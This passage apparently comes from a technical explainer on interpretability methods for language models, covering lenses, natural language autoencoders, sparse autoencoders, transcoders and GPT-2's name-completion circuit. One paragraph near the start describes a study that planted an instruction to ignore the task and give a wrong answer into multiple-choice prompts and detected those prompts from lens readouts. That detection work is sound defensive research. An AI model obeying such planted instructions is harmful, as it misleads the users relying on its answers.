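For GPT-2 small, the matrix has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000 per layer. Learning a new unembedding for each layer would mean training about 38.6 million entries per layer. The researchers started each matrix as the identity, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. They trained for 250 steps, and training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics cards.

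Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had lower perplexity, and so better predictions, than the logit lens on all the model families they tested. These include GPT-2, for which they plot the results as curves without giving numerical values. The tuned lens was also much less biased on GPT-Neo-2.7B. The gain matters less on GPT-2 than on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, since the logit lens already gives sensible readouts on GPT-2. Because OpenAI never published GPT-2's validation data, Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens's translators for GPT-2 on a different collection of text, the Pile.

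How a prediction changes across layers can be informative in itself. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an inserted instruction to ignore the task and print a wrong answer. A program trained only on tuned-lens readouts from normal questions identified the altered ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. It did worse with logit-lens readouts on most tasks. But an older method that uses the vectors of a single middle layer did about as well or better on all but one task, so the readouts weren't necessary for detection.

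### Does a trained map show what the model uses?

A trained map, like any probe, can find information in a vector that the model never uses. For example, a probe might identify parts of speech even if the rest of the network didn't use that information.

The tuned lens learns to match the model's own output and never sees the correct next token, which removes one incentive to learn more than the model has. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same directions. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as the average change in its output when one erases $v$, replacing the vector's component along $v$ with its average:

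$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big( f(x)\, \|\, f(x \text{ with } v \text{ erased})\big)\Big]$$

They searched for the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions from the residual stream and ran the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

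In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether changing the vector shifts the lens's prediction and the model's prediction in the same way. They used Pythia 160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, and replaced the part of the vector along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. The two shifts agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

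These results are good evidence that the tuned lens relies only on information the model also uses, but they don't establish whether the lens shows a prediction at the layer where the model forms it. Suppose the stream contains a direction for France at layer 3, and the model uses it to retrieve "Paris" at layer 9. During training, the translator could learn that this direction usually leads to "Paris", and show "Paris" at layer 3. Erasing the direction would change both the lens's prediction and the model's, and replacing it with the direction for Italy would shift both towards "Rome". The lens would therefore pass both tests even though it showed "Paris" six layers before the model retrieved it.

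### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, reports that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead in this way, showing the answer where researchers would want to see the intermediate steps. The paper describes the tuned lens as less useful than the plain logit lens for studying internal computation. It proposes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which also uses one matrix per layer but derives it from the effects of small changes to the stream.

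If one nudges the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly, the final vectors at that position and all later ones change too. For small nudges the change is roughly linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompts}}\left[ \frac{\partial x^{\text{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}} \right], \qquad \text{readout} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{LN}_{\text{final}}(J_\ell\, x^{\ell})\big)$$

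If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers.

A direction could be active whenever the text is in French without being used by any later layer or the unembedding. The tuned lens could use it to predict French words because it correlates with French output, but the J-lens would give it no weight because nudging it changes no logit. Averaging over prompts is meant to deal with skipping ahead. Nudging a direction for France raises "Paris" in a question about capitals, but over a thousand varied prompts its most consistent effect is probably on words like "France" and "French".

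Because the average includes effects on later positions, the J-lens shows words that the model might produce later, as well as the next token. One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readout includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component of the stream with an "ant" component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

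But the model doesn't always use a word that appears in the readout. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language, but when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Interpreting a readout therefore still requires an intervention on the particular task, to test whether the model uses the word there.

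The J-lens also misses most of what is in the vector. The components it can express account for at most about 10% of the variance in the stream. They have far more influence on what the model can report than their size suggests, but the rest includes grammar and other information needed to predict text. Each direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic version can't name a concept that takes several tokens to write. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, but the lens may be failing to detect meaningful content there.

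They ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4.5, repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and ran some on Opus 4.6. Neuronpedia also hosts J-lens readouts for open models. The formula applies to GPT-2 unchanged, but the division into early, middle and late layers comes from much larger models and may not hold for a 12-layer model.

### Having a language model describe the vector

A ranked list of tokens can't easily express a thought like "a polite complaint about a late delivery". Several newer methods have a language model describe a vector's contents in sentences. The simplest, such as Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), insert the vector into a prompt. For example, one could run a model on "Tell me about X", replace the vector at "X" with the one under study, and read how the model continues. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues note in *Natural Language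 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that models can do this to some extent without extra training, but that fine-tuning works much better.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's vectors. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies an oracle that is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The oracle receives a question in ordinary text, with the vectors in reserved places in the prompt, one for each token of the original input. Training requires questions with known answers, such as what the original text said. The oracle's answers to other questions, such as what the model is planning, depend on how well it generalises from that training.

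Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, avoid the need for known answers. One language model, the verbaliser, receives a vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a small error, and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

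$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average vector. The researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input text. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Researchers can test the descriptions causally by editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of the vector at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the description to fit a mouse instead, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the residual stream made the model end the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

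GPT-2 would be a poor choice for writing such descriptions. The oracle or verbaliser is usually a copy of the model under study, which works for recent models because they can follow instructions and summarise. Describing GPT-2's vectors would probably require training a stronger model to read them.

### How often the descriptions are invented

These models write fluently whether or not the vector supports what they write. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence has little to do with whether its answer is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the vector doesn't contain it.

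The most detailed figures are for natural language autoencoders. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One language-model judge split each description into separate claims and compared them with the original text. Another judge saw only the description and answered questions about the text, such as what its topic was or whether it mentioned a certain name.

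| Model whose vectors are described | Questions answered correctly | Claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The two columns are compatible because a false claim can still be informative. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of its vector gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. Both names are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text was about somebody's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, where claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

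The right-hand column measures how often the text so far doesn't support the descriptions, not how often they are wrong about the vector. A vector may contain a prediction of what comes next, and an accurate description of that prediction would count as unsupported because the text hasn't reached that point. Nobody has a record of the vector's true contents to check the descriptions against. Anyone with the original text could easily answer the questions in the middle column, so good answers show that the descriptions keep some of the information in the vector, but not that they reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

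More training doesn't solve the problem. In Anthropic's experiments on Claude, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that the link between reconstruction and truth can be weak. It compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the usual way and one whose first training stage used deliberately implausible descriptions. They reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first one's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. One possible reason for the similar FVE is that even the implausible descriptions usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and that token may be enough to reconstruct much of the vector.

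Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. The vectors and their reconstructions all have length 1, so the squared error of a guess $u$ is $2 - 2\,h \cdot u$. If the vectors that fit a description $z$ have the average $\mu(z)$, the best possible guess has an expected error of

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

Suppose a vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, and predicting it gives an error of 2. Correctly describing the vector as "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the error is still 2 and the description gets no credit.

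Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as right. On the three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. The reward still depends only on the vector, so the verbaliser can be rewarded for a false claim whenever that claim helps the reconstructor.

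## Sparse features of the residual stream and their automatic labels

A lens turns a whole residual-stream vector into one list of tokens, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into one description. A sparse autoencoder splits the vector into features, and each feature then gets its own short label, just as each neuron does.

### Why single coordinates are poor candidates for labels

The rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues showed that nothing in GPT-2's design distinguishes the vector's 768 coordinates, its most obvious parts, from other directions. Neurons are different because GELU is applied to each one separately.

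*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found the coordinates of Pythia's residual stream no more interpretable than random directions, although trained transformers do store some information along individual coordinates, probably as a side effect of the optimiser. For one coordinate, an apostrophe label based on its top excerpts would have been badly misleading, because many of its highest values fell on apostrophes but they explained very little of its behaviour at middle and low values.

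### How a sparse autoencoder splits a vector

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes an activation $z_i$ for every latent, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions $d_i$, one per latent:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the activations:

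$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The penalty favours reconstructions that use few latents. Suppose the stream had only two coordinates and the autoencoder had three latents, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the vector (3, 4) exactly by setting the first latent to 3 and the second to 4, for a total activation of 7. It could also set the third latent to 5 and leave the others at zero, for a total of 5, so training favours the single latent. The directions must all be held to the same length, because otherwise training could make them long and the activations tiny, and the penalty would have no effect.

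The penalty also introduces an error. With only the third latent active, the loss is $(5 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at

$$z = 5 - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, the latent settles at 4.5, and the reconstruction is 10% too short. Researchers call this shrinkage.

Other algorithms are better than autoencoders at finding sparse explanations of a vector. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because a very powerful algorithm might recover features that the model cannot detect. An autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as an MLP layer, so the model could probably detect whatever the encoder can.

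Joseph Bloom published a set of twelve autoencoders for GPT-2 small in February 2024, one for the residual stream at the start of each layer. Each has 24,576 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the stream, and he trained them on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text. (The same method works on the outputs of attention heads, as *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports.)

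### What the reconstruction leaves out

At layer 2, about 19 of Bloom's latents are active on an average token, and together they account for 98% of the variance in the stream. At layer 8, about 65 are active and they account for 93%. Replacing the real vector with the layer 8 reconstruction raises GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to 3.45, which means the probability of the correct next token falls by about 14% on a typical token.

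These figures apply only to the first 128 tokens of a text, the length Bloom used in training. On longer texts, the layer 1 autoencoder raised the loss to about 6.

Many researchers judge an autoencoder by comparing the increase in loss from using its reconstructions with the increase from setting the whole vector to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by that measure. But when GPT-4 ran on the autoencoder's reconstructions, it did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

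Labels for latents cover only the part of the residual stream that the latents reconstruct. If a rare behaviour depends on something the reconstruction leaves out, even accurate labels will not cover it.

### A latent's page on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia has a page for each latent in Bloom's set. The excerpts for latent 1028 in layer 2, for example, would come from 24,576 passages of OpenWebText, each 128 tokens long. This latent is active on 0.011% of tokens, which would be about 350 of the 3.1 million tokens in those passages. An average latent in this layer is active about seven times as often.

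The page also lists the tokens that the latent's direction promotes and suppresses most. Here are some of them:

| Promoted | Score | Suppressed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "liness" | 1.10 | "yip" | −0.85 |
| "clean" | 1.06 | "doms" | −0.78 |
| " cleaner" | 0.98 | "CVE" | −0.74 |
| " linen" | 0.87 | "opez" | −0.70 |
| " slate" | 0.86 | " Briggs" | −0.69 |

Only the promoted tokens, not the suppressed ones, have an obvious connection, although the list leaves out any effects the latent has through the ten layers that follow.

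GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the latent "mentions of cleanliness and hygiene-related terms", and GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to cleanliness and cleanliness-related concepts". Both explainers used OpenAI's original format of tokens and activations, which doesn't include the promoted tokens. Those tokens cast doubt on both labels, because "liness" completes "cleanliness" but " slate" completes "clean slate", which has nothing to do with hygiene. The latent may respond to the word "clean" in any sense. One could check by running GPT-2 on "a clean slate" and "the kitchen was spotless". If only the first phrase activates the latent, both labels are wrong about what it detects.

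Visitors to the site can have a label scored, by simulation for example, but a label can appear there without a score.

A latent need not correspond to any single coordinate of the residual stream. Latent 23446, from a second set of autoencoders that Bloom trained on layer 8, is labelled "references to audits and auditing processes" and promotes " audit", " auditor" and " accountant". On Neuronpedia, the coordinate with the largest weight in the latent's direction holds 0.7% of the total. An even spread over all 768 coordinates would give each about 0.13%, so no coordinate comes close to representing audits by itself.

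Bloom trained this second set to study feature splitting, in which one latent in a small autoencoder corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a clear case in their one-layer model. Their autoencoder with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, while the one with 4,096 had three. One of the three fired mainly on letters in base64 text and another on digits. The researchers had to decode the text to find that the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary characters. "Base64" would be a fair label for the single latent but too broad for any of the three.

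The researcher chooses how many latents an autoencoder has, so its latents can't be taken as the definitive list of what GPT-2 represents. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty $\lambda$ to look for a natural stopping point, but accuracy fell smoothly as the latents became sparser, with no bend in the curve to suggest one correct decomposition.

### Keeping only the strongest latents

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, removed the penalty and set the number of active latents directly. Their k-sparse autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

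$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

Training then minimises only the reconstruction error. If the encoder in the example with three latents takes the dot product of (3, 4) with each direction, the results are 3, 4 and 5. Setting $k = 1$ keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exact.

The researchers trained these autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and on GPT-4. To test for shrinkage, they fixed which latents were active on each token and searched for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's activations in autoencoders trained with the penalty, but not in k-sparse ones. The k-sparse autoencoders also gave better reconstructions for the same number of active latents. Their disadvantage is that they use exactly $k$ latents for every token, even when fewer would be enough.

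Gao and colleagues also measured how widely a latent affects GPT-2's predictions. They removed one latent at a time and recorded the change $\delta$ in every token's logit, at that position and later ones, over 16 tokens in total. For $N$ changes, the share of tokens affected is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sum_j |\delta_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}}\right)^2$$

If a tenth of the logits change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, the result is 0.1. If the changes follow a bell curve, the result is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64. Removing a single coordinate of the stream gave about 0.60, so coordinates hardly differ from random directions on this test either. Removing a latent gave 0.10 to 0.14.

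Latents therefore have much more specific effects than coordinates, but 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens. The ten promoted tokens on a Neuronpedia page are a small sample of those tokens.

Testing English labels for precision was too expensive at this scale, so the researchers described latents with short token patterns that allow wildcards. A program builds each pattern by trimming an activating passage to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, then checking which of the remaining tokens matter. Some patterns worked far better than others. One example had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

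They then used the patterns to predict every latent's activation, rebuilt the layer 8 vector from the predictions, and ran the rest of GPT-2 small on it. This preserved more of the model's performance than an explanation based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. Such pairs are a weak baseline because they account for only the simplest part of what GPT-2 does, but this is one of the few tests on GPT-2 that used the explanations together. Larger autoencoders with fewer active latents did better.

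Gao and colleagues say that many of the latents' weaker or randomly chosen activations still don't fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

### Labels for latents and for other units

Cunningham and colleagues compared labels for latents with labels for four other kinds of direction in the residual stream of the six-layer model Pythia-70M: single coordinates, random directions, principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) and independent components (directions along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve). GPT-4 wrote the labels, and GPT-3.5 simulated the activations on five top excerpts and five random ones.

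The latents scored highest by a wide margin in the early layers. By layer 4 they were level with the independent components, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage over any of the alternatives. The researchers suggest that late latents are easier to explain by the output tokens they promote, which GPT-4's prompts did not include. For example, one latent in the last layer promotes closing brackets of every kind.

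Independent components were the strongest alternative, and researchers still study them. Neuronpedia added a set called ICA Lens for GPT-2 small in November 2026, along with the model's MLP neurons.

Some labels were poor despite the higher average. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The second was labelled "actions performed by a subject or object", which is vague enough to fit almost any sentence.

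The clearest comparison with neurons comes from Anthropic's one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues had Claude label each latent or neuron from text that activated it, then use only the label to decide which tokens it promotes. Half of the candidate tokens were promoted and half were random, so guessing would give 50%. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. Because the labels were based only on activating text, the result also shows that the text that activates a latent is a fair guide to the tokens it promotes.

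Neither comparison used GPT-2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels for latents of GPT-2 small but not for its neurons. It is also uncertain how much of the advantage would remain with a stronger explainer, given the more recent argument for returning to neurons.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

A high label score is good news only if a model that had learned nothing would score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether it would. They trained k-sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

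| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Fully randomised | They replaced all weights with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Randomised except embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained embedding and unembedding |
| Untrained | They used the model's original weights from before training |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

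The noise control is an example of failure, because a word enters the model as a different vector each time and no latent can respond to it consistently.

Llama-3.1-70B labelled 100 random latents from each autoencoder and judged the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label describes the tokens marked in a passage. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also broadly alike for trained and randomised models, and often far worse for the noise control. Changing the size of the autoencoder or the number of active latents didn't alter the result.

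Latents can have good labels even when they come from a transformer with random weights. Such a transformer still receives the same vector each time "the" appears in its input, and its layers carry much of that vector forward. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that fires on "the", and an explainer can correctly label it "the word 'the'". The label describes a property of the text that the transformer did not have to learn.

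Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, $x = Ds$, where most entries of $s$ are zero. After multiplication by any random matrix $W$, it becomes

$$Wx = (WD)\,s$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so a second autoencoder can find them just as well. In experiments on artificial data, a random MLP's output looked sparser than its input. The researchers do not settle whether random transformers mostly preserve structure in the text or add structure of their own.

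One measurement did separate the models. For each latent, the researchers computed the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each distinct token $t$ in its top excerpts, and then the entropy

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if latents in later layers respond to more abstract things. In randomised models, it tended to stay low. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, though, because the noise control had the highest entropy.

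*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder rather than the transformer. Autoencoders whose encoder or decoder stayed frozen at random values did only modestly worse than fully trained ones when their reconstructions replaced the model's activations. When groups of five latents were used to detect given concepts, the gap was 3 to 8%. When the decoder could move slightly from its random starting point, the reconstructions were about as good as a fully trained autoencoder's, and sometimes better. Gao and colleagues had already pointed out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could have a direction for every possible vector, and so reconstruct everything perfectly without finding any structure.

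A good average label score for Bloom's latents therefore doesn't establish that GPT-2 learned the features they describe, or that it uses them. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders can find learned features in trained models. They argue only that we can't determine from the average score whether an autoencoder has done so.

It is also unclear how strongly the result applies to GPT-2 small, which was not tested. In Pythia-70M, randomised models scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is near the lower end of the range of sizes tested. Running the same control on it would take little compute.

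### The defence from downstream effects

Bricken and colleagues had anticipated the objection in 2023. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of computer code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone would produce. Their model was tiny, which fits the larger gap that Heap and colleagues found in small models. They also relied on people reading the latents rather than on an average score.

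Bricken and colleagues' stronger argument is based on how latents affect later layers. An autoencoder learns only from the vectors at its own layer, not from what later layers do with them. So if a latent fires on Arabic text and also raises the probability of Arabic characters, the match can't be an artefact of the autoencoder's training. They checked for such matches by reading the tokens that latents promote, by removing latents, and by holding a latent at a high value while the model wrote text. The text fitted their interpretations of the latents.

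This is a good reply for latents that someone has tested in this way, but the objection still applies to the average label score, which usually contains no information about downstream effects.

The list of promoted tokens can be misleading evidence for GPT-2, because the model's unembedding matrix is the transpose of its embedding matrix. A direction that still contains the embedding of " audit" will therefore promote " audit" even if no layer ever uses it. It would also promote words with similar embeddings, perhaps including " auditor". The cleanliness latent offers better evidence, because "liness" and " slate" are plausible continuations of "clean" rather than words that resemble it. The best evidence would come from testing whether removing the latent makes GPT-2 less likely to complete "clean" with "slate" than removing a random direction of the same size does.

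### Cross-layer transcoders and the greater-than task

An autoencoder describes what is in the stream at one layer, but it doesn't explain how GPT-2 computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation. It reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through sparse latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. With $z^{\ell}$ for the latents that read from layer $\ell$, the prediction for layer $m$ is

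$$\widehat{\text{MLP}}^{\,m} = \sum_{\ell \le m} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to m}\, z^{\ell}$$

plus a constant. A latent from layer 3 can therefore add to the output of layer 9 directly, without a chain of similar latents in between to pass the information along.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small with 49,152 latents per layer and 589,824 in total, 16 times the number of neurons. About 79 are active at a time. Its token accuracy is 59%, which apparently means that GPT-2 makes the same top prediction on 59% of tokens when the transcoder replaces all its MLP layers. The researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in when they study a particular prompt, so that GPT-2's MLP outputs stay exact. They then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are latents, tokens and errors, and whose links estimate how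 much each node contributes to the next.

They chose a task that other researchers had already traced, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons make later years more likely and earlier ones less likely.

The graph led to latents with a similar role. The latent that contributed most to the prediction "18", which is in layer 8, fires before larger years in passages full of dates, including one date in Roman numerals. Another fires before the largest number in a series, whether the numbers are years, prices or percentages. In both cases, the excerpts suggested a more general role than the original experiment could have revealed.

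Some latents had no counterpart in the earlier work. One promotes even years and suppresses odd ones when the first year is odd. The excerpts that activate it most strongly contain phrases such as "pros and cons" and "right or wrong", where it fires on the word between the opposites. None of them contain years. Another latent promotes multiples of five. A third promotes numbers ending in 2 after numbers ending in 1, and fires before a "2" in numbered lists.

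People chose these latents for their clarity and described them by reading the excerpts, so they don't test automatic labels, but they do show a problem that automatic labels would share. The researchers tried every possible first year and plotted which second years each latent promoted, and for several latents the plot disagreed with the excerpts. The layer 8 latent appears from its excerpts to detect the larger of two dates. In the task, it mostly promotes years above 60 whatever the first year is, so it can favour 62 even after 90. Another latent affected the predictions only when the first year was 11, although its excerpts contained many other numbers.

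Goodfire offers two possible reasons. The plots show each latent alone, while GPT-2's prediction depends on all of them together. The method was designed for neurons, which write one vector each, whereas a transcoder latent writes a different vector to each later layer. The researchers also picked the latents from a single prompt, which probably favoured ones specific to the number 11.

The transcoder made the search much faster by finding relevant parts of GPT-2 without the long series of interventions that the 2023 study needed. But it gave a messier account of the mechanism, with narrow latents that look more like a table of special cases than a general comparison of numbers. The description of the even-number latent as a detector of opposites is still a guess. If it is right, removing the latent should make GPT-2 less likely to choose an even year after an odd one, and less likely to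 follow "pros and" with "cons".

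## How attention heads are analysed and labelled

A neuron or a latent has one activation at each token, so an explainer can read the tokens alongside their activations and look for what the highly activating ones have in common. An attention head has no single activation per token. At each position, it spreads its attention over that position and all earlier ones, then adds a vector whose direction depends on what it reads from them. On a 64-token excerpt, a neuron has 64 activations, while a head has 2,080 attention weights and 64 output vectors. Before labelling a head, researchers have to decide which of these values the label should describe.

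### Where a head looks and what it copies

The split that Elhage and colleagues made between where a head looks and what it copies corresponds to two matrices. Write $\tilde x_i$ for the normalised residual stream at position $i$. Before the softmax, the head's score for reading position $j$ from position $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\tilde x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \tilde x_j \;+\; b_Q \cdot W_K\, \tilde x_j}{\sqrt{64}} + c_i$$

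The query-key (QK) matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ determines which pairs of vectors match. The other terms in the attention score come from GPT-2's biases, and *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) writes them out for each head. The query bias $b_Q$ lets a head favour some tokens regardless of the current token. The key bias affects only $c_i$, which is the same for every $j$ and so cancels in the softmax.

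If the head puts all its attention on position $j$, it adds

$$W_O W_V\, \tilde x_j$$

plus a constant. The product $W_O W_V$ is the output-value (OV) matrix. In GPT-2 small both matrices have 768 rows and 768 columns, but each passes everything through only 64 numbers, so a head can compare or copy only a small part of the stream.

A label needs to cover both matrices. In GPT-2 small, heads 9.9 and 10.7 (head 9 of layer 9 and head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero) both attend to an earlier name in sentences where a name should come next. Head 9.9 makes that name more likely, and head 10.7 makes it less likely. The label "attends to names" fits both heads. "Copies names" would distinguish them, but it doesn't specify which name head 9.9 copies when the text contains several.

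*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how early studies treated attention weights as explanations of a model's behaviour. The patterns were persuasive because some heads linked verbs to their objects or pronouns to the people they referred to. Critics then showed that a large weight does not always mean a large influence. For example, a head that has switched off by attending to the first token has a very clear attention pattern but adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers came to expect evidence from interventions as well.

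### The circuit that completes a sentence with a name

The best-studied group of heads in GPT-2 small completes sentences that need a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured GPT-2's performance by subtracting the repeated name's logit from the correct name's logit. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

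To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, an interchange intervention restricted to one route through the network. They saved a head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names, then ran the original sentence with the saved output substituted in. They kept all other heads' outputs at their original values, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLP layers. If the logit difference fell, the head had been helping to produce the answer directly.

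Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. Wang and colleagues then worked backwards, patching the routes from earlier heads into the queries of these three, then the routes into the heads they found that way, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each token which token came before it |
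| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Attend from the last token to the second "John", and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to "Mary" and raise its logit |
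| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Have little effect unless the name movers are missing |

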